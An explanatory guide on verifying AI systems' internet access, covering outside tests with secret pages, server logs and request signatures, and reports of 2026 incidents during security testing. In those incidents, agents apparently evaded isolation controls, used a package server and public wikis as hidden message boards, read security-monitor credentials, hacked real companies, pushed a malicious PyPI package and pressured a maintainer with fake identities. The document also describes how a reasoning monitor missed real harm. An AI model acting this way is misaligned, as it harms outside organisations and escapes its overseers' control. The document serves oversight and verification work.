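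A model can still provide useful leads. If it runs a command in its sandbox, the output comes from the sandbox and may be good evidence about the network settings. But the investigator has to confirm that the command ran, because earlier Claude models often made up both a command and its result. The serving software's log would show whether it ran. Without the log, the investigator can look for outside confirmation, such as OpenAI's later report, which confirmed the proxy settings that Willison got from ChatGPT.

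## Testing a deployed system's network access from outside

Anyone with a user account and a small web server can learn a good deal about how a chatbot gets its information. The tester publishes a page that nobody else knows about, asks the chatbot to read it, and checks the server's log to see who visited. The log is better evidence than the chatbot's account of its connection because the tester keeps it, but it covers visits to only that one server.

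### Step 1: read the provider's documents

The tester first needs a prediction of how the system will access the network, which the provider's documents on search, page fetching, code execution and crawlers should supply. One such prediction is that ChatGPT will fetch a test page live, under the user-agent name ChatGPT-User, from an IP address on OpenAI's published list. Providers edit these documents, so the tester should save a dated copy.

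The prediction has to be about one product, because a company's products differ in their network access. Anthropic's code execution tool has no internet connection. But Anthropic also offers Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts whole agents for developers. Its sandbox can install packages and call outside services, according to Notte (2026), which sells browsers for such agents. Developers can also run the sandbox on their own machines under their own network rules, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

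Whether a deployed system can search the web also depends on its settings. OpenAI's September 2026 documentation for agents lists three search modes: live, cached and disabled. If the developer has left search out, a user can't turn it on by asking for a search, though the model may still answer from its training.

Providers use different names for different kinds of visit. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, builds its search results with OAI-SearchBot, and fetches pages to answer users' questions with ChatGPT-User. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, and the browsers it hosts for Claude use the name Claude-Agent. A visit from GPTBot is therefore not evidence that a ChatGPT conversation reached the page.

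The documents also state how each visitor treats robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid. Anthropic says its bots obey the file. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person requested the page, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them. A visit to a forbidden page could therefore violate one company's declaration but not another's. The simplest option for this test is a robots.txt file that allows all visitors.

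### Step 2: publish a page with a random string

The test page needs two random strings, one in its address and one in its text. The tester has to give the system the address, so the system can repeat the first string without reading the page. It can repeat the second only if the page's text reached it somehow.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used addresses of this kind to study AI agents that operate a browser. They gave every visitor a separate copy of their test website at an address ending in ten random characters, and the server returned an error for any address they had not issued. If each character is a lowercase letter or a digit, the number of possible addresses is

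36^10 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15.

A program that guessed a thousand addresses per second for a year would have about a 1 in 116,000 chance of finding one particular page. If a visitor requests the page, the tester can therefore assume the visitor learned the address from someone.

That holds only if the tester keeps the address private. It should not appear on another page, in an email or in a chat app that generates link previews. An unlinked page on an existing site is better than a new domain, because automated scanners watch the public registers of security certificates, which list new domain names.

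The second string should be in the page's plain HTML. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't support pages built in the browser with JavaScript, so it could visit such a page and still miss the string. The tester then opens a new conversation, asks what the page contains, and notes the exact time.

If the website's log shows no visit, the request may have failed before it reached the server. OpenAI tells advertisers that many websites are behind several layers of protection, including bot-blocking services such as Cloudflare and Akamai. These services can also answer a request with their own stored copy of the page, which leaves no line in the website's log. The tester should switch off any such service for the test page or also read the service's logs.

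The random string also guards against invented citations. A link in an answer does not show that the system opened the page, because a model can make up a plausible address or cite a real page solely from its training data. If the tester doesn't control the page, they can use a developer account to compare the links in the answer with the full list of addresses that OpenAI's search tool reports. If a link is missing from the list, the model probably didn't get it from that search.

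### Step 3: identify the visitor

Each request normally includes a name for the software that sent it, called the user agent. The name is weak evidence of what sent the request because any program can send any name, as Cloudflare points out in its developer documentation. For example, a stranger's scraper can send the name ChatGPT-User, and an AI agent can send the name Chrome.

The IP address is harder to fake, because the server sends the page back to that address. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the addresses their bots use, and Anthropic says that a crawler using an address on its list comes from Anthropic.

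People often look up who owns the address instead of checking the list. This causes mistakes because AI companies rent servers from cloud companies. According to TrustMyIP, a site that offers address checks, 18 of the 23 blocks of addresses on Anthropic's list belong to Google Cloud and three more to Microsoft's Azure. Some website owners see "Google Cloud" and conclude that a real ClaudeBot visit is fake. The opposite mistake is to treat any Azure address as OpenAI's, although Microsoft rents Azure servers to many other customers.

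A cryptographic signature is the best of the three identifiers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a draft standard for signing requests, known as Web Bot Auth. It works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. The request includes the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
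3. The website gets the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

If the check succeeds, someone who holds the key published at that address signed the request. The check does not show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse the signature until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. They also let operators tie a signature to one page.

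*ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) describes a test from August 2025 that shows why the tester should look at all three identifiers. Willison asked ChatGPT agent to visit a page on his site and recorded the complete request. The user-agent header identified the visitor as Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. He at first thought OpenAI was hiding the agent's identity, but then found a signature that pointed to a key on chatgpt.com, covered the exact page and expired after an hour. An ordinary server log would have kept the misleading user-agent and dropped the signature, so the tester should set the server to record full request headers.

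A missing signature reveals very little about who sent a request. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep checking addresses and names too. Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request gives the website no information about the sender, not even whether it is a person or a program.

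If a visitor has a generic browser name, an unlisted address and no signature, the remaining evidence is its behavior on the page. Wang and colleagues recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students doing the same tasks. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such behavior and on technical details of the browser detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. Wang and colleagues warn that later agents may behave more like people. The method also needs a page with forms and buttons, so it can't detect a tool that only downloads the text.

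### Step 4: change the page and ask again

The system may have just read the page or used a stored copy. To find out which, the tester replaces the random string in the text, keeps the address the same, and asks again in a new conversation. If the answer contains the new string, the system got the text after the change. If it contains the old one, the system used a stored copy.

A system that fetches a test page live may still read other pages from stored copies. When a user gives a Gemini model a link, the tool described in Google's *URL context* checks Google's internal index first and contacts the website only if the page isn't there. A test page is new, so the first request for it is likely to be live even if most requests for older pages are not.

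Stored copies of web pages can mislead ordinary users as well as testers. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a developer who wanted to try a new feature of Slack, the workplace chat service. Claude's fetch tool returned an old copy of Slack's documentation, and Claude treated it as current. Anthropic's list of settings includes one that lets developers skip the stored copy in newer versions of the tool, but someone using an ordinary chat may not have that option.

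A system can also report recent facts without live access. In *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, Berry (2025) set OpenAI's search tool to use only stored pages and found that it could answer questions about events a few hours old, even though OpenAI's fetcher never visited the website in that mode. Berry works for a company that tracks how websites appear in AI answers. OpenAI's documentation describes the setting, so the index is less hidden than the title suggests. OpenAI also supplies its search tool with real-time feeds for sports, weather and finance, so a correct answer about today's football score is not evidence that the model opened a website.

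Anyone with a developer account can use Berry's test. The tester asks for a summary of the page with live access off, then with it on, and checks the log each time. A few minutes later, the tester repeats both requests. If the system can now summarise the page with live access off, the earlier live visit probably added the page to the index. If the second live request leaves no line in the log, OpenAI probably reused its copy even though live access was on. The tester has to use the current search tool because the older preview version ignores the setting and always behaves as if live access were on.

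### Step 5: try the code sandbox

The code sandbox may have different network access from the web tool, so it needs a separate test with its own unlinked page. The tester asks the system to run a short program that fetches the page with an ordinary web request. If the provider says the sandbox can install packages, the tester can also ask the system to install a common one with the standard installer. The results should match the provider's documentation.

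The tester has to confirm that the program itself made the request. In ChatGPT, for example, a file from the web may have come through the separate download tool. The request's user-agent string can help distinguish the two, because a simple program usually sends the name of its software library, while the download tool sends ChatGPT-User. Some products show the program and its output, which the tester should save because the model's own statement that it ran the program is not enough evidence.

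This step should stay within the provider's terms of use. If the ordinary request fails, the limit has held for that request and the test is over. Looking for another way out would mean trying to break the provider's security, which requires the provider's permission. If the request succeeds even though the documents rule it out, the tester should save the log, stop, and report the result to the provider.

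### A worked example

Suppose a company offers an assistant called Wren. According to the company's documents, Wren reads web pages either live or from a cache, and its code sandbox has no network access. For live visits, the documents list the name Wren-User, signed requests and IP addresses that begin with 192.0.2.

The tester publishes a page at /p/q7m2xk9vd4 that contains the string h3vt80wqzr. The test then goes as follows:

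- At 10:04 the tester asks what the page contains, and Wren gives the correct string.
- At 10:40 the tester changes the string to n5cy27jkfa. A minute later Wren, in a new conversation, still gives the old one.
- At 11:15 the tester asks once more, and Wren gives the new string.
- At 11:30 Wren runs a short program that requests a second unlinked page, and the program stops with a connection error.

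The server's log for the morning, with the result of the signature check added at the end of each line, is:

```
10:04:07  192.0.2.41     /p/q7m2xk9vd4  Wren-User  valid signature
10:05:12  198.51.100.23  /p/q7m2xk9vd4  Chrome     no signature
10:31:50  203.0.113.77   /              Wren-User  no signature
11:15:02  192.0.2.58     /p/q7m2xk9vd4  Wren-User  valid signature
```

The visits at 10:04 and 11:15 are live fetches of the kind the company declared. The log shows no visit at 10:41, when Wren gave the old string, so that answer came from a stored copy. The second page does not appear in the log, which fits the claim that the sandbox has no network access.

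The visitor at 10:31 used Wren's name but had neither a listed address nor a signature. It requested only the home page, which anyone can find, so it was probably someone else's bot with a forged name.

The visit at 10:05 is hard to explain. Somebody requested the secret URL 65 seconds after Wren did, from an unlisted IP address and under the name of an ordinary browser. Wren's developer might have a second, undeclared fetcher, or might pass URLs to another company. The tester's own web host might also have passed the URL on.

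Willison ran into a similar problem. Just over a minute after ChatGPT agent opened his unlinked page, Microsoft's search crawler requested it too. He tried a second page, and the crawler of Yandex, a Russian search engine, visited it. Both crawlers were genuine. Microsoft's verification tool confirmed the first, and the name registered for the second one's network address belonged to Yandex. He tried a third page, got both crawlers, and published his conclusion that ChatGPT was leaking page addresses to search engines. A reader then asked whether he had turned on Crawler Hints, a Cloudflare feature that tells search engines when a website's content changes. He had, and ChatGPT had nothing to do with the visits. Repeating the test didn't help, because the setting on his website caused the same error every time.

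The tester could add a comparison group by publishing 20 unlinked pages, asking Wren about 10 chosen at random, and opening the other 10 once each in an ordinary browser. If 10 pages then get extra visits for reasons unrelated to Wren, the chance that they are exactly the 10 it read is 1 in 184,756, since that is how many ways there are to choose 10 pages from 20. If all 20 get extra visits, the cause is probably on the tester's side. Even a clear result would not show whether the extra visitor belonged to Wren's developer or to another company the developer had given the addresses to.

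### What each observation supports

| Observation | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows older facts but can't give the string on the test page | Training memory | A web tool that is switched off, or a block in front of the website |
| The system knows this morning's news | A search index, live search or a data feed | The user mentioned the news earlier in the conversation |
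| The system gives the old string after the page has changed, with no new line in the log | A stored copy | The product remembers an earlier conversation |
| The system gives the new string, and the log shows a signed visit or a listed address | A live fetch by the web tool | Very little |
| The sandbox installs a package but can't reach the test page | Limited sandbox egress | The test page was down or blocked the request |
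| A program in the sandbox reaches the test page | Sandbox egress that extends to unfamiliar websites | A separate tool fetched the page |
| Programs in the sandbox reach several unrelated servers with different kinds of traffic | Open network access | A proxy that allows many destinations but not all |

The test page is new and obscure, so it would not be on a list of approved sites. A successful request from the sandbox therefore suggests that the operator doesn't use such a list. It doesn't show that network access is fully open, because the operator could still block email or remote logins. An outsider should test for open access only if the provider offers it as a setting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their coding agents.

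### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine that is openly connected to the web. In August 2025 Cloudflare used a version of this method to accuse the company of using undeclared crawlers to read websites that had blocked its declared ones.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how they tested customers' complaints that Perplexity was crawling sites that prohibited it. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and set firewall rules to block Perplexity's two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers contained details of their content.

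Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the site then received requests from an undeclared client that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. This client used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. Across the sites it handles, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared fetcher and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared client.

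When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lacked details from the pages, which suggests that this visitor had been supplying the text. The test doesn't flag every AI assistant. When Corral and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT, the fetcher read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor followed. The fetcher stopped again when they replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page.

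Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity's statement that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity (2025) also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method and declined to answer questions. It argued that its assistant is not crawling when it visits pages because users ask about them.

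If Perplexity's figure is right, its own use accounts for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it (45,000 out of 3 million). Outsiders can't tell which company is right, because Cloudflare published no logs and said only that it recognised the visitor using a mix of machine learning and network signals.

The reply does much less to explain the test on the new domains. Other BrowserBase customers could account for millions of requests elsewhere, but not for how the contents of Cloudflare's test pages got into Perplexity's answers. Perplexity admits using BrowserBase itself, which might explain it and would fit the generic browser name and the unlisted addresses. In that case, though, Perplexity did read the pages through an undeclared visitor. I think the test is good evidence that this happened on Cloudflare's domains, but much weaker evidence of how often it happened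 elsewhere. Cloudflare did not report how many domains it used or how many questions it asked, and it had a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for blocking bots.

The user agent alone would not have justified Cloudflare's accusation. The one it called stealthy matches, except for Chrome's version number, the user agent Willison recorded from ChatGPT agent that month. But OpenAI's agent signed its request, and Perplexity's crawler did not. Perplexity's argument about users is also more reasonable than it may sound, since OpenAI and Google now say that robots.txt may not apply to their own user-triggered fetchers. Still, website owners can't block a fetcher by name unless it identifies itself.

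Signatures could settle a dispute like this one. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major give an example of a request signed by both an AI agent and the rented browser it uses. A website receiving such a request could tell a Browserbase visit made for Perplexity from one made for another customer, if both companies chose to sign. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* describes the company's work with Cloudflare on Web Bot Auth.

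### What an outside test can't exclude

All five steps can give exactly the results expected from the documents even if the system has other connections. The tester's log records only visits to the tester's server, and a system with open network access could contact thousands of other machines without contacting that server.

The test also covers only the access that one account gets on one day. The provider may give other customers, its own staff or its research systems different access. A test of the deployed system can't show what the model could reach during training either.

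Outside services that a user has linked to the system, and companies that supply its search results, can make further requests that the tester never sees.

Agents that run on a user's own computer, and so use that person's IP address, are especially hard to recognise. Wang and colleagues note that not all browsing agents identify themselves, so a website owner who finds no AI names in the log can't conclude that no AI agent has visited.

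## How unintended internet access was discovered in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The outside test described above could not have detected this, because it examines products on sale and these models were running in private test environments. The published accounts are useful to a verifier because they usually report who noticed the access, which records revealed it and how long that took. They also show that a developer can honestly but wrongly declare a system offline.

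OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline. A contractor's mistake connected Anthropic's and Meta's models to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access on purpose, and some of them misused it.

A verifier needs different evidence in each case. If someone left a connection open by mistake, checking the settings or making one trial request would reveal it. If an agent has overcome the controls, the settings may look fine, and only a record of the traffic will show the problem. If the tester allowed access, the connection itself is not evidence of a problem, and the verifier needs to check what the agent did with it.

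### What OpenAI saw before July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to see the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet connection, only access to the package server. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and described this set-up as "a highly isolated environment".

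The isolation had first failed eight weeks earlier, on 26 May, the date OpenAI later gave for the first connection to an outside address through the package server. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging notes with other agents through the package server.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

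Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the package server. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs three times. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

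I have some sympathy with the June decision, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, and an alert about scanning would go off in many harmless runs too. The May observation was much better evidence, since a run that is supposed to be offline should make no outside connections. The team that saw it had enough information to raise the alarm, but the company did not respond to the agents' internet access until July.

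### From the intrusion to the disclosure

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, looking for answers to their test tasks. Hugging Face noticed first, through security software that uses a language model to sort warning signals, a combination of which pointed to a break-in. The company cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

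Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company knew that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. It considered two possibilities: a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an openly available model without safeguards. Both assumed that an attacker was using the model, and Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement. The logs clearly showed what the agents had done, but not that they belonged to a company that was testing them.

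Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An investigator who expects to analyse this kind of evidence should have such a model ready.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer and possible victim, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents had been in Hugging Face's systems four days earlier.

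OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of credentials connected with the package server, not Hugging Face. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

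In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This fairly describes how OpenAI's investigation began, but Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion six days before OpenAI's alert, and OpenAI learned of its own part in it while investigating something else.

The hours after the alert also show why a verifier should want copies of logs kept outside the developer's network. At 14:43, while the runs were still going, agents read hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials could potentially interfere with the records that investigators later rely on. Hugging Face's records were at another company, so a compromise of OpenAI's network didn't put them at risk in the same way.

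### Why the two sets of records were convincing together

On 20 July OpenAI's responders were going through files from an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used the account for storage. Among the files were Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI got in touch, and the two companies found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response to the attack.
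- The hostname of OpenAI's package server had come up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the same account at Organization 1.

Each company had collected its evidence independently and for its own reasons. Hugging Face's public post had not mentioned any of the three details, so neither OpenAI nor a hoaxer who wanted to claim responsibility could have learned them there.

Credentials are long random strings, so two companies won't come across the same ones by coincidence. But two unrelated intruders could hold the same credentials, because the agents had started from ones that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, where anyone could find them. OpenAI is therefore right to say only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident.

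The matching hostname is less likely to be a coincidence than the matching credentials. Suppose that before comparing records, someone at OpenAI thought there was a 1% chance that the two incidents were the same. Suppose also that an unrelated intruder would have the same leaked credentials one time in ten, and that the name of OpenAI's package server would appear in an unrelated attack one time in a thousand. If both matches were certain to appear when the incidents were the same, the credentials would raise the chance from 1% to about 9%, and the hostname would then raise it to about 99%. These figures are invented, but the hostname would probably still be the stronger evidence under other estimates.

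OpenAI found the credentials in the shared account, so the two matches are partly the same discovery. It would therefore be wrong to multiply in the account as a third independent piece of evidence.

Much of the detailed evidence came from an outside code sandbox that belonged to neither company. Investigators rebuilt about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left there, according to a passage from Hugging Face's technical timeline that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

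The two companies' timelines don't fully agree. In Hugging Face's timeline, as reported by Dubach, the agents first ran a command with full privileges on the outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists them first running code on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30 and first gaining full privileges at 11:34. The discrepancy suggests that an event either company describes as the "first" is the first in the records it recovered, but it doesn't cast doubt on the link between the incidents.

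### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, had supplied the environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company knew until the review, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents, in April.

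The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. In one incident, Claude took login details from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but this did not lead anyone back to Anthropic.

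Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, and the three incidents took place in six of them. If someone had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, the chance of missing all six would have been

(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.96.

A reasonable-looking audit would therefore have found nothing about 96% of the time, or 98% if each incident had taken place in a single run. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean runs would have ruled out only rates more than about 70 times the real one.

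Long runs on tasks that no model has solved are a good place to start for an auditor who can't read every run. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Irregular reported that models usually went astray late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

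### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The runs they recorded also had internet access, and in one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

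The company's first count was thus correct but not complete, because the list of 141,006 runs left some out.

I would trust the first stage of the wider search more than the second, because an IP address in a transcript doesn't depend on how the model describes its situation. Anthropic tested some newer monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classified the run as causing no real harm.

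In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. When researchers replayed the PyPI run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

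### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also been online in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of them had exploited a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target. Until Irregular told it, OpenAI apparently did not know about this breach, although it had spent the previous week investigating a different one.

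Meta confirmed the next day that one of its models had hacked another company. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta said that an error by its testing partner had given the model internet access. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model had "gained unauthorized internet access". On Meta's account, the connection was already open and the model's unauthorised act was the hacking. The senator's wording instead suggests that the model had defeated Meta's controls, as OpenAI's agents had defeated OpenAI's.

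Google was the last of the four. Its models had got into three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. According to Willison's blog (2026), Google knew by July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that the hacks had not warranted disclosure because its model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real. For about two months, therefore, Google's silence was not evidence that nothing had happened.

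Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* offers an explanation for why nobody noticed sooner. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, and existing monitoring tools flag those too. This makes it hard to judge what the model does, but detecting that a supposedly offline machine has contacted a public address is much easier. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped.

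Irregular's account is the weakest of those published by the companies involved. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its incidents involved a different one. Irregular also doesn't say how many incidents there were in total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one, and that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. Readers have to work out how many companies were affected from the developers' separate statements.

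### When the tester allowed the access

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so its case did not involve a failure of isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

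The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's traffic, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

A random check would have worked for AISI's tests. Since 10 of the 122 runs were affected, someone who read 30 of them at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same method had no realistic chance of working for Anthropic's tests because the problem was much rarer there.

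As with Microsoft's Tay, though, a check for unauthorised connections would have found nothing, because the agents were allowed to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* draws the same distinction between this case and Anthropic's own incidents at Irregular. Mythos 5 did serious things in both cases, but it would be false to say that it "escaped onto the internet" in either.

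### How long each discovery took

| Case | Began | Detected or acted on | Delay | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | 2 days | Hugging Face's security software |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General traffic monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents online after the rebuild | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | An alert about credentials |
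| OpenAI's agents online for the first time | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days | The same alert, though one team had seen signs in May |
| Anthropic's earliest incident in the first review | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |

The organisations that discovered incidents quickly were monitoring their own machines or traffic at the time. Anthropic already had the evidence, but nobody had searched it for such incidents. It could find a seven-month-old incident only because it had kept the transcripts, so a verifier should ask an operator early on how long it stores its records.

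OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. The PyPI run is also a reason to be cautious about monitors that rely on models' reasoning.

### Traces that outsiders found

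Two discoveries in September came from people outside the companies. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had been using public wikis as a message board, as Willison describes. The agents were working on a web research task and were supposed to have controlled web access, but they found that they could edit the wikis and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. About a week later, three of the four researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed this.

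The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to its database. Willison notes that the edits to Wikipedia's practice pages seem to have started on 12 May, a day after the first test edits on one of the wikis in the earlier report. He guesses that the same group of agents, or a similar one, made both sets of edits. Close dates are weaker evidence than matching credentials, because unrelated events often happen in the same week.

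OpenAI's August report gives 26 May as the earliest confirmed date on which agents wrote a file to an outside platform. Records that OpenAI did not control show that the wiki edits began about two weeks earlier. OpenAI was reporting on the Hugging Face incident and had no obligation to list everything its agents had done, but the earlier edits show that the report is not a complete history.

More cases came out in October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that since a breach involving Medicare, the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't. Anthropic described agents that had acted on websites it did not name. Two sources told The New York Times, which Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's site. Anthropic had said in September that it had found no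 other incidents of similar severity, which did not rule out smaller ones like this.

### What this means for products on sale

None of these incidents is evidence that ChatGPT or Claude, as customers use them, has secret internet access. The agents were being trained or tested, mostly on hacking tasks, and often without the safeguards that come with the products. OpenAI also let some of its agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the ones that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board.

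The safeguards probably make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. A second safeguard, which reviews risky actions in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three. Both companies were testing their own products against incidents they had already studied, so these results are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of attack.

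However, some of the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, were on general sale in other configurations. The weights that customers use contain the ability to find a way onto the internet, or to break into a poorly protected company once there. Training, filters and the network boundary restrain that ability, and an outsider can check the network boundary much more easily than the training or filters.

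Verifiers should also give less weight to a bare assurance that a system is isolated because of these incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular all had reason to want their tests offline and had access to all the logs, but were still wrong for weeks or months. Their products may be better protected than their test environments were. A company would need to produce traffic records from its products to show that, since the incident reports cover only training and testing.

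## Checking a stated compute figure by arithmetic

When a developer states how much compute it used to train a model, an outsider can often calculate the amount in two ways, either from the model and its training data or from the chips and how long they ran. If the results differ widely, at least one of the published figures is wrong or incomplete. The check needs no access to the developer, but it can test only whether a declaration is correct, not whether it is complete.

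### Two estimates of the same run

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. To process a token, the chips multiply each of the model's parameters (the numbers in its weights) by some value and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also requires a pass backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much work, so four more operations, and the total is six:

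training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

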